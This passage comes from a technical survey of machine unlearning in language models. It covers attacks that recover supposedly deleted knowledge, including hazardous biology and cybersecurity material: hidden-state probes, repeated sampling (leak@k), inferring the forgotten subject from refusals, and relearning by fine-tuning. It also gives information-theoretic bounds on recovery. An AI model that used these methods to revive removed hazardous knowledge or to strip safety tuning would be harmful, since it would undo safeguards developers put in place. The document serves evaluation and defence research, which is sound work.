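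On WMDP, the probe results also conflicted with multiple-choice accuracy, the usual test of forgetting. The RMU model had the lowest accuracy of three methods, 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5%, which normally counts as the best forgetting, but the probes recovered more from it than from the other two. Earlier researchers had found RMU robust, but their simpler probes only chose among the listed options. A method can disrupt that choice and still leave enough information for a full answer.

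The probes are good evidence that internal layers contain more information than the output text shows. They are weaker evidence that the extra information is memory of the forget set, because no reference model retrained without that set was probed. A probe trains on hundreds of the deleted answers and may learn their style and common themes. If the test answers are guessable, it could then score well even on a model that never saw the forget set.

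### Sampling the same answer many times

An attacker without the weights can still get past a single harmless answer by sampling again. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose measuring the worst of k sampled replies instead. If each reply receives a leakage score between 0 and 1, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

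the expected value of the highest of k independent scores. For a yes-or-no score, this is the probability that at least one of k replies leaks.

They estimate it from 200 replies per question. If c of the 200 leak, the estimate is the proportion of all possible groups of k replies that contain at least one leak:

1 − C(200 − c, k)/C(200, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two leaking replies out of 200, the estimate is 1% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 100. It is unbiased, and it varies less than the result of simply drawing k replies and keeping the worst.

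The table shows their results on TOFU, where the models had to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. A reply counts as a leak if an automatic classifier judges that it implies the correct answer. The models sampled from their full vocabulary at a temperature of 1. GradDiff trains a model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK are more recent methods. NPO+ENT, PMC and RULE are attempts to make forgetting hold up under sampling.

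| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | Gap to the retrained reference at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | +26.4 points |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% | +21.3 |
| NPO+ENT | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% | +14.2 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% | +12.3 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% | 0 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% | −2.0 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% | −7.0 |
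| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | −47.3 |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | −58.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues take the rise with k as proof that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but their reference model, which never saw the 20 authors, also answers 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. Many of the questions are about details a model can guess, such as an author's genre, and the classifier may accept some wrong answers. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between an unlearned model and the reference. For NPO, this gap grows from 3.7 points at one sample to 12.3 at 128, so repeated sampling does expose something that a single sample mostly misses. BLUR-NPO and LoUK show no such gap at any k in the table.

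On MUSE-News, scores measure how many of the answer's keywords appear in the reply. NPO's score rises from 0.23 for one reply to 0.94 for the highest-scoring of 128, and BLUR-NPO's rises from 0.12 to 0.79. Guessing can also produce correct answers here. One question was about the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. NPO's greedy answer was irrelevant text, but one of 64 samples contained the right number, 669, as did one of the retrained reference's 64 samples.

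On WMDP, the RMU model leaked more as k rose, while the NPO model's multiple-choice score stayed at 26% for every k. NPO had damaged the model too badly for sampling to help. Given an "I don't know" option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

Leakage on TOFU depended heavily on the sampling settings. With a nucleus sampling threshold of 0.2, which leaves only the few most likely tokens, leakage barely rose with k even at a temperature of 1. With a threshold of 1, it rose with k even at a temperature of 0.2. A provider can therefore block much of this attack by fixing a low threshold, if it also withholds token probabilities.

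### Passing once and failing at a hundred

A model can pass a single-answer test and fail at k = 100 because greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first. Suppose the deleted answer's first token has a 2% probability, and the rest of the answer follows half the time. Greedy decoding never returns the answer, however often the tester repeats the question. A single random sample returns it 1% of the time, so the probability that at least one of 100 independent samples contains it is 63%.

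The first token is often the main obstacle to recovering a deleted answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues examined a deleted answer of £45.50, the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit an average probability of 18%, and the average rose to 86% by the last digit. These averages come from only two replies that leaked the answer, but we would expect this pattern if unlearning had blocked the start of a memorised answer and left the rest intact.

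An average over single samples can hide opposite changes in how often different questions leak. With NPO, 19% of the TOFU questions leaked under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of replies leaked under sampling. These rates are close because two changes nearly cancelled out. Under sampling, questions that had been safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of replies, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

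The average also predicts leakage poorly for large k. If every question leaked in 20.6% of samples, 16 samples would expose 97.5% of the answers. The measured figure for NPO is 55.8%, because some questions leak almost every time and others hardly ever. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a power law in which each doubling of k reduces the share of questions still unexposed by a fixed proportion, about 14% for NPO and about 10% for the retrained reference. An attacker who has already sampled 100 times therefore gains little from ten more samples.

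Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) took an earlier approach to the same problem in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They sample many replies to a question and calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next one leaks. The limit holds with a chosen confidence and requires no assumptions about the model's output distribution. They applied the method to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the upper limit on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. These limits are not measured leak rates, since a small sample can also make them high. Safety-tuned models similarly produced more harmful content in 1,024 sampled replies than their greedy answers suggested.

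Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this earlier work measures leakage one reply at a time and so misses what an attacker gains by trying repeatedly. The objection is only partly fair, since a limit on the probability of a leak in one reply implies a limit for k replies. If none of 1,024 test replies leaks, then with 95% confidence the probability that each further reply leaks is below 0.29%. This still allows a probability of up to 25% that at least one of the next 100 replies leaks. Leak@k is a point estimate and provides no such guarantee.

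Their other objection is stronger. Scholten and colleagues score TOFU replies by word overlap with the correct answer. A reply that gives an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction scores 0.8 out of 1 because the rest of the sentence matches.

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Scholten and colleagues train the model to give less varied replies to forget questions, which reduced the spread of leakage in their tests. In the later comparison, this method, NPO+ENT, leaked slightly more than plain NPO. RULE samples the model during unlearning and adds every leaking reply to the forget set. In the hidden-state paper, Reisizadeh and colleagues train the model against their own probes. They report in the introduction that this method achieves perfect forgetting on TOFU and reduces leakage among 64 samples by 82.7%, but their results table shows a fall from 84.3% to 73.7%,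 a reduction of about 13%. The retrained reference for the same task scored 56.5% in the leak@k study.

### When silence identifies the secret

RULE's score of 4.1%, apparently the best in the table, is far below the 62.2% scored by a model that never saw the authors. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would guess correctly much more often. RULE's model must either avoid these questions or avoid the correct answers, and an attacker can learn from either behavior.

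Suppose a question has four equally plausible answers, and an unlearned model always names one of the three wrong ones at random. No reply contains the right answer, so leak@k is zero for every k. After 5.5 replies on average, the attacker has seen all three wrong answers and can infer the fourth, which gives them the full 2 bits.

A model that refuses instead may protect the answer but reveal what its developer wanted removed. That can itself be sensitive, for example if a medical assistant refuses to discuss one patient's connection with a particular treatment. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could find the forgotten subject from text replies alone. The attacker starts with a list of candidate subjects and example questions about retained material, looks for subjects that draw unusual refusals,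 and directs more queries to the most suspicious ones.

The researchers tested the attack on three open models, three unlearning methods and three benchmarks. When a model had unlearned only one subject, the attack always identified it. On TOFU, the attack could make up to 5,000 queries, while there were 804,138 possible combinations of subject and question. When the researchers let it stop early, it needed about 2,500 queries. Without early stopping, it also reconstructed 87% of the removed questions on average, although more than 40% of the questions it proposed were not in the forget set.

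The comparison with 804,138 makes the search look more impressive than it is. There were only 223 candidate subjects, so identifying the target takes only 7.8 bits of information. If each reply is either a refusal or an answer, 90% success requires at least seven queries by Fano's inequality. If models always refused questions about the removed subject and never refused others, checking the subjects one at a time would take 112 queries on average. The attack needed thousands because models also refuse questions about subjects that nobody removed. Fairer comparisons are a standard adaptive search with the same budget, which succeeded in 87.5% of runs, and random search, which succeeded in 18.5%.

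Tests of whether a model still gives the deleted answers did not predict how easily an attacker could find the subject that had been removed. On PISTOL, a benchmark about relations between pairs of entities, the answers from models unlearned with NPO shared no words with the deleted answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96% of the removed questions.

Au and colleagues chose the forgotten subjects at random after the original training, so the original models contained no information about the choice. Unlearning wrote that information into the weights, and the refusals exposed it. The chain of Golatkar and colleagues covers this kind of leak because its target can be any fact about the forget set, including who it is about.

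## Fine-tuning as a query: separating recovery from fresh teaching

After an attacker trains a model on text that contains the deleted answer, a correct reply may come from knowledge that survived deletion or from the new training. An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. They applied 100 removal requests to Yi-6B, an open model, using gradient ascent, which runs training backwards so that the model gets worse at predicting the texts to be removed, called the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 16.8%. Brief training on the same set then raised it to 80.8%, higher than before unlearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning strengthens the features tied to the forgotten data. A simpler explanation is that training on the test texts improves almost any model's score on them. Giving the original model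 the same extra training would show how much of the gain comes from the training alone.

Experimenters can separate what a model retained from what fine-tuning taught it in two ways. They can keep the answers out of the fine-tuning data, so that by the data-processing inequality any correct answer must come from the weights the model had before fine-tuning. Or they can apply the same fine-tuning to a reference model that was never trained on the material and measure how much it learns.

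### Training on some deleted facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) unlearn a set of facts and split it randomly into two parts. The attacker trains the model on the correct answers to one part, then tests it on the other. If the facts are independent, this training cannot teach the model the held-out answers, but it can undo any general suppression that unlearning imposed on both parts.

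Their standard for removal is strict. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let W be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if I(W;Y) = 0, meaning that a different true answer would have left the weights the same, apart from chance. Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so they use accuracy on the held-out facts as a proxy.

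The experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, and four data sets.

| Data set | Content | Where the model learned it | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major twentieth-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten subject groups | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | At least 88% |
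| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Extra fine-tuning | High for RMU, under 35% for GradDiff and RIA |

Besides GradDiff and RMU, Deeb and Roger tested RIA (random incorrect answer), which trains the model on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. The attacker trained the model on 628 questions, and the test used 157 others. Unlearning used plain statements, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one wording.

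The recovery rate is the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after the attack, divided by the original model's held-out accuracy after the same training. It slightly overstates the attacker's success, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 52.8%. Its margin above guessing would be 79% of the original's, so the attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

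Pretrained facts remained recoverable after stronger unlearning. On Years, the deleted dates could be recovered even at RMU settings that cut accuracy on retained material to 25%. RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations to make harmful fine-tuning harder, also failed to prevent recovery. After a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, the attack scored as well on the defended model as fine-tuning did on the original.

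The birthdays gave a different result. A model that had never seen them reached 31.2% after the same attack, so a recovery rate under 35% means that GradDiff and RIA left little for this attack to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to reverse. They had only one data set taught by fine-tuning, but the same concern applies to TOFU, where models also learn about invented authors through fine-tuning. Success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove something learned in pretraining.

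An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite for birthdays, with the attack recovering the information. The data in that version listed a few names twice with different birth years. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the result for GradDiff and RIA changed.

To check that the attack can find knowledge that is certainly present, Deeb and Roger also hid some deliberately. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, up to 98% accuracy, and then unlearned by training only the second half. The model now got 35% of the deleted birthdays right and 82% of the others. After the attack it got 83% of the deleted ones. With errors spread evenly over the wrong options, an accuracy of a on four-way questions is worth

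2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3

bits per question, so the answers had shown 0.04 bits per birthday before the attack and showed 1.07 afterwards. All of the increase must have been in the layers that unlearning never touched.

### Independence, format and guessing

The argument requires that the model can't infer the held-out answers from anything else it knows. The birthdays meet this condition because they were drawn at random. The Years dataset is more doubtful. One question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A model that remembers Franco died in 1975 can work out the answer even if unlearning erased the accession date. An MMLU question asks whether the moving coil of a certain wattmeter should have high or low resistance, which someone who knows enough physics can deduce.

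A high score on such questions still shows that the weights contain enough to answer them, which is what matters to a developer worried about misuse. But a model retrained without the deleted fact might score just as well, so the score does not show that the fact itself survived. To test this for pretrained facts, Deeb and Roger would have had to repeat the pretraining without them.

The control scored 31.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because of how the researchers chose the figure. They tried six learning rates, checked the held-out accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result. If all those measurements were independent, this selection alone would raise a guessing model's score to about 31%. They are correlated, so the true effect is smaller, but the control gives no real sign of shared information.

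Another objection is that the training and test questions share a format, so the attack may simply repair damage that unlearning did to the model's ability to pick a letter from a list. If so, the low score before the attack may reflect a broken format more than hidden knowledge. But the objection does not explain the high score afterwards, because a model cannot learn from practice with the format that the invented Aidan Li was born in 1965.

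Guessing cues are a more serious problem. If the correct option tends to be longer or more specific than the others, a model can learn this from the training questions and apply it to the held-out ones. The original model would learn it too, which pushes the recovery rate towards 100%. Testing a model without the knowledge would measure this effect, but only the birthday set has such a control, and its options are all bare years, which don't differ in length or specificity.

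RIA trains the model on a sentence for every wrong option but never for the right one, so the weights may reveal the right answer as the option left out of training. An attack that taught the model to pick the least familiar option could then recover every fact, even if none of the original memory remained. The low figure for birthdays suggests that Deeb and Roger's attack did not teach the model to do this. But a method that treats the right answer differently from all the wrong ones can hardly satisfy I(W;Y) = 0.

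A low score after the attack is weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on some facts would not recover the others. By contrast, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond forgetting* that methods like RMU push the internal activations for all forget texts towards one target vector, usually a random one that stays fixed throughout. If the vector changed at every update, the pushes would point in unrelated directions and the activations would stay close to where they began. If every fact is displaced in the same way, training on a few of them should easily reverse the displacement for all, which may be why RMU was the only method for which the attack recovered the birthdays.

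The test also has no obvious version for skills, because nobody can split the ability to write code into parts that carry no information about each other.

### Topic or sentence structure

Deeb and Roger's attacker holds part of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on loosely related, harmless text can also restore removed material, an effect they call benign relearning. In one TOFU example, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law" instead of naming *Le Petit Sultan*, a book by an invented author. It named the book again after training on questions that mentioned only another of that author's works. Attacks like this succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. Training for more than 40 steps lowered the success rate again.

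Hu and colleagues also tested relearning from public information on models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They collected public articles related to 15 test questions, had GPT write general background paragraphs from them, and checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. A language model then graded the answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, close to the level before unlearning. Part of that rise may be restored fluency, since the unlearned model's replies were barely readable and the grade reflects the quality of the whole answer.

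They attribute benign relearning to topic, so text more closely related to the forgotten material should recover more of it. A toy experiment shows how this could work. They trained Llama 2 7B to memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists. The relearning text consisted of pieces of the lists that stopped at "Anthony", so it never included "Mark". The table gives the share of 100 test prompts for which the model produced the pair.

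| Relearning steps | Pair repeated once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made each name less likely in its position but left the association between them intact. Once further training made "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" became likely too, and this happened sooner when the names had appeared together more often in the original training.

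In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence structure matters more than topic for recovery. They began with BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu and others that sorts relearning texts by topical relevance. BLUR's reported results showed the strongest recovery from the most relevant texts, but the sets of texts differed in size, and one pass through a larger set involves more updates. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps, between 4 and 30 depending on the benchmark, and recorded the best result along the way. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, lorem ipsum placeholder text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

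Their experiment with the full names of deleted TOFU authors directly compares the effects of topic and question format. They compared the relearning set of name questions about different authors (same format) with a set of other questions about the deleted authors (same topic). After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the same-topic set recovered no names even with many updates, while the same-format set recovered names after only a few. A reference model retrained without the deleted authors stayed at 0% with both sets, at every check up to 47 steps.

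The contrast is even stronger than Yoon and colleagues describe, because the same-author questions contain the deleted names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti comes from, with the answer Kuwait City, while the corresponding target question asks for the name of the author from Kuwait City with a certain birth date. Relearning failed even with these names in the training set, yet it succeeded with the same-format set, which lacked them. Only the same-format set was free of the answers, although the paper says that neither set gives them away.

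Yoon and colleagues explain the result by splitting each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name itself. During unlearning, the model's error rose faster on the template than on the name. Training on other authors restores the template, and the model then produces the name as before. The driving-test price that Reisizadeh and colleagues examined fits this account, since the model had trouble mainly with the first digit. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the errors on template and name rose together. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the same-format attack recovered nothing.

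Some of Hu and colleagues' own results support the structural account. In the experiment with names, relearning on Japanese text that ended in "Anthony" recovered the pair in 9% of prompts, no better than gibberish. Women's names in English, which share the form of the original lists but not their content, recovered it in 20%. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered it every time. The gap between 9% and 20% is not large with 100 prompts, but the crucial name had little effect in the wrong kind of text.

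The case for structure is weaker outside TOFU. Yoon and colleagues measure structural similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one text into another, scaled from 0 to 1. For the Harry Potter questions, their three relearning sets score between 0.177 and 0.189, with the placeholder Latin between the other two. Such close scores mostly show that none of the sets resembles the questions. Equal recovery from all three would also make sense if almost any training weakened a shallow suppression, regardless of the text's topic or structure.

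The two accounts may apply to different targets. Recovering a book title may depend on whether the model will talk about its author, while recovering a full name may depend on the sentence that leads up to it. Structure is the harder problem for a company that offers fine-tuning, because the company can screen customers' data for the deleted people or subjects but can hardly reject ordinary questions for having the same structure as the deleted ones.

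### A network small enough to inspect

In a large model, researchers infer what unlearning left behind from the model's behavior. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer networks, where researchers can inspect what remains directly. The networks learned logical formulas, such as "yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each group of inputs, called a clause, stands for a fact, and its encoding is visible in the first-layer weights.

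The researchers erased one clause in three ways. The first, gradient ascent, works as it does in language models. The task-vector method trains a copy further on the clause and subtracts the change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again detected the clause in 80% of the cases where it was present. The table shows median recovery times for formulas whose clauses share no inputs.

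| Erasure method | Training on the deleted clause | Training on the other clauses | Training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, with 54% of runs failing | 9 epochs |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, with 17% of runs failing | 10 epochs |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | Every run failed | Every run failed |

The distilled network is the closest thing here to a retrained reference, because its training data left out the clause. Its weights bore almost no resemblance to the original encoding. It needed 17 epochs to learn the clause, while the network that had undergone gradient ascent needed 7, so what remained of the clause in that network saved the attacker about ten epochs. Training on the other clauses never taught the distilled network the deleted one, so when the same training restored the clause in another network, the information must have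 come from that network's old weights.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the distilled network failed even when the training data included the deleted clause along with the others. Kodama and colleagues think its new encoding may leave little room for additional clauses. If so, the 17 epochs partly reflect the network's difficulty in learning any additional clause, as well as the absence of the deleted one.

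They also asked whether fine-tuning retraces the path of the erasure. For each neuron, they calculated how much of the weight change during recovery lay along the direction that would restore the original weights. The averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, whereas a random change to four weights would average about 0.42. They conclude that recovery reverses the erasure rather than drifting at random.

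However, that measure ignores the sign of the movement, so a step away from the original weights counts as much as a step towards them. The inputs in a clause play the same role, so training is likely to raise or lower their weights together, and either direction would give a value near 1. In the runs where the deleted clause returned, its return is better evidence that the networks moved back.

### How much training brings back how much

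The table lists the main published measurements of relearning, which differ in training data, attack length and definition of success. The last column shows how the same training affected a model without the material, where the researchers reported it.

| Unlearned model | Attack budget | Recovery | Model without the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger: three methods, pretrained facts | 628 other deleted facts, up to 6 passes | At least 88% of the original model's accuracy | Not reported |
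| Deeb and Roger: GradDiff and RIA, random birthdays | 628 other deleted facts, up to 6 passes | Under 35% of the original model's accuracy | 31.2% correct |
| Hu and colleagues: name pair with 7 repetitions | Lists without the second name, 17 steps | From 0% to 100% | Not reported |
| Yoon and colleagues: TOFU names, SCRUB method | Names of other authors, up to 47 steps | Full recovery | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues: gradient ascent, 100 requests | Forget set, one brief run | From 9.1% to 80.0% | Not reported |
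| Xu and colleagues: WAGLE, 50 requests | Half of the retain set | From 37.8% to 46.9% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues: RMU, 3-billion-parameter model | Retain data only | Extraction score from 0.054 to 0.123 | 0.071 |
| Chen and colleagues: RMU, 3-billion-parameter model | Retain and forget data | Extraction score from 0.054 to 0.755 | 0.082 |
| Kodama and colleagues: gradient ascent, two layers | Deleted clause | 80% detection after 7 epochs | 17 epochs (distilled network) |

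The learning rate used during unlearning strongly affects how much an attacker can restore. Xu and colleagues repeated the run of 100 gradient-ascent requests at several rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, relearning on the forget set restored accuracy completely. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, forget-set accuracy reached only 2.1% after relearning, but accuracy on retained material was also near zero and stayed there, so the training had ruined the model instead of making it forget selectively.

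In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The exception was a model unlearned with WAGLE, which limits unlearning to the weights with the most influence on the forget set, and attacked without any forget examples. Training on half the retain set recovered about nine of the 41 points the model had lost. In another run with a higher learning rate, unrelated text recovered fewer than four of 51 points. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is needed because the result describes an attacker with poor data. The models had also lost 10 to 14 points on retained material.

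Chen and colleagues explain why the attacker's data should matter so much. In a linear layer, the update to a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. If an input is active on forget texts but inactive on retained ones, training on retained texts doesn't change its weights, so the effects of unlearning on them remain. Adding forget examples activates the input, and its weights start to change.

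RMU's results on the 3-billion-parameter model seem to illustrate this. Under an attack with retain data only, its extraction score rose by 0.068, about a third of the 0.211 for gradient ascent. With forget examples added, RMU's score rose by 0.700 and gradient ascent's by 0.376. RMU therefore looks much safer than gradient ascent under the first attack but less safe under the second. The reference model gained at most 0.022 in any of these attacks, so fresh teaching explains almost none of this reversal.

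Retain data can even recover more than forget data. On the 1-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent had badly damaged general performance. Retain data alone raised the extraction score from 0.086 to 0.284, while forget data alone raised it only to 0.153. The retained text contained none of the deleted answers, but training on it repaired the model's ability to answer questions, which also brought back deleted answers.

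Chen and colleagues also try to predict relearning without running an attack. Their score, the forget–retain alignment gap, rises when unlearning changes weights that matter for the forget set and spares those that matter for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Most of that correlation arises because the score separates methods that prune selected weights from those that adjust all of them slightly. Among the four methods of the second kind on the smaller model, the ranking by average score is the exact reverse of the ranking by robustness. RMU has the highest score and recovers most, while NPO has the lowest and recovers least.

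The paper's own pruning method, FRP, sets weights to zero if they matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. In its strictest version on the smaller model, the mixed attack raised the extraction score only from 0.055 to 0.104, close to the reference. However, general performance was 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the reference, so part of the apparent robustness may simply reflect a weaker model.

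Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, also examine the weights, but to find out what kind of change unlearning made. They measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, before and after unlearning, on the forget set, on related material the model should keep, and on general text. When applied to Llama 3.1 8B to unlearn hazardous knowledge, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than 1% on all three, which TRIAGE classes as no operation. RMU changed it by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on related material and 0.2% on general text.

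A method that changes almost nothing in the model has probably left the knowledge in place, but Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change does not prove removal. RMU makes a clear and fairly localised change, yet Deeb and Roger, and separately Chen and colleagues, found that relearning restored a great deal of the knowledge. Such diagnostics can reveal that a method only appears to remove knowledge, but they cannot measure how many examples an attacker would need to recover it.

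### Why a fixed budget does not give a minimum

Every successful attack sets an upper bound on how much training recovery requires. If 17 training steps recover a removed name, an attacker needs at most 17. A lower bound would have to hold for every attack, including those nobody has tried, and a failed experiment rules out only the data, learning rate and number of steps it used. Deeb and Roger accordingly define the developer's goal as finding the removal method that allows the least recovery under the strongest possible attack. Their experiments approximate that attack by searching over learning rates.

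A fixed budget is still useful for comparing methods if readers treat the ranking as specific to that attack. The ranking of RMU and gradient ascent reverses when the attacker's data change. The training method also matters. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, recovered names faster than training the whole model. Hu and colleagues did much better against RMU when they knew which layer it had corrupted. They recovered multiple-choice answers easily but could not get the model to complete sentences. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a 2026 result by Bakman and others in which a single fine-tuning step revived forgotten knowledge.

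In Kodama and colleagues' networks, training on the deleted clause itself raised performance to the 80% threshold in every run, whichever of the three unlearning methods had been used. With enough training, a network that had never seen the clause would also reach the threshold, provided it could learn the clause at all, so no unlearning method could pass this test or should be expected to.

When the training data left out the answers, longer training did not always recover them. More than half of the gradient-ascent runs in the two-layer networks still failed after 60 epochs of training on other clauses, as did every distilled network. Hu and colleagues' attack on TOFU got worse after 40 steps. These failures do not prove that the information was gone, because a different attack might have recovered it.

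Recovery times are most informative when the unlearned model is compared with a reference model given the same training. If the unlearned model takes seven epochs and the reference takes 17, this indicates that something survived unlearning and saved about ten epochs of training. Most studies of language models report only the unlearned model's time. If a method withstood 50 steps of fine-tuning, a developer cannot tell from that number alone whether a model without the knowledge would have withstood 50 or 5,000.

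## How much information an attacker must supply to an unlearned or a safety-tuned model

A counting argument can prove a minimum number of bits that an attacker must supply, although failed attacks cannot establish a minimum amount of training. If the weights contain nothing about a random target, the training data must provide all the information about it. The minimum is large for restoring a deleted book but practically zero for removing a refusal, because an attacker who wants a safety-tuned model to answer has no missing text to supply.

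### Counting the models that training can reach

If the starting weights, training code, settings and random seed are fixed, the final model depends only on the training data. If the attacker supplies N examples and each is one of 2ᵇ possible texts, there are 2^(Nb) possible data sets, so training can produce at most 2^(Nb) final models. Each model gives one answer to a fixed prompt if it always chooses the most likely token.

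Now let the target T consist of C random bits, and suppose the starting weights contain no information about it. The set of reachable answers then does not depend on T, so the probability that it includes T is at most

2^(Nb) / 2^C = 2^(Nb − C).

This limit holds even for an attacker who knows T and encodes it in the examples, and an attacker who does not know T can only do worse.

If the starting weights W do contain some information about T, the final answer draws on two sources, and Fano's inequality gives

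I(W;T) + Nb ≥ (1 − ε)C − 1.

An experimenter can use this in reverse. A successful recovery with few supplied bits proves that the weights held the rest.

Suppose a developer has tried to remove 1,000 independent facts from a model, each with four equally likely answers. The answers contain 2,000 bits in total. An attacker then trains the model on ten examples of 100 bits each, which supply at most 1,000 bits about the answers. At one bit per character, each example is about as long as a short sentence. If the model had kept no trace of the facts, it would answer all 1,000 correctly with probability at most 2^(−1000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the attack reliably restores every answer, the weights must already have contained at least 1,000 bits about them.

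That is only half of the total, because the calculation lets the attacker use every bit of every example to encode the facts. An ordinary example is a question and its correct answer. Each one supplies only 2 bits about the facts if the choice and wording of the questions do not depend on the answers. Ten such examples supply 20 bits, so the weights must have held the other 1,980. The held-out-facts test of Deeb and Roger is the extreme case, because its examples supply no information about the facts tested.

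Partial recovery is also evidence that some knowledge survived. Answering 90% of the facts correctly takes at least 1,373 bits, and ordinary examples would again supply 20 of them. Ten examples written as code could in principle bring a model that retained none of the facts to about 81%, so under the cruder count only a score above that proves that something survived.

Any other choice the attacker makes using knowledge of the answers adds to the information supplied. Deeb and Roger chose the best of 36 results, which can add up to 5.2 bits. This is negligible for 1,000 facts but not for a yes-or-no target.

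For a short secret the bound has little force. The deleted 16-digit number has 53 bits, so a single sentence has room for it.

The same count applies to the parameters that the attacker trains. If the attacker trains P parameters, stored with 16 bits each, at most 2^(16P) final models are possible. Restoring all 2,000 bits by training fewer than 125 parameters would therefore prove that some of the information was already in the model. Real models store less than 16 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports the same figure for a small adapter added to Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the adapter's true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an empty model would need about 1,000 trained parameters to learn the 1,000 facts.

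### Information that training absorbs

Most of the bits in an example never become useful knowledge. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much does. Imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the correct answers for a training set. Both have the questions and identical copies of the model. Alice encodes each answer using the model's current probabilities, so an answer with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. Both then train their copies on it before moving to the next. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost of the n answers minus the cost of n fresh ones under the final model:

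EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before it trains on that answer, and L_test is its average loss on new answers after training.

Suppose a suppressed model initially gives each of the four options a 25% probability, and training on ten examples fully restores its knowledge. Encoding the ten answers takes at most 20 bits, so the EDL is at most 20 bits, while the other 990 answers take 1,980 fewer bits to encode. This imbalance is a sign that training has elicited knowledge the model already had.

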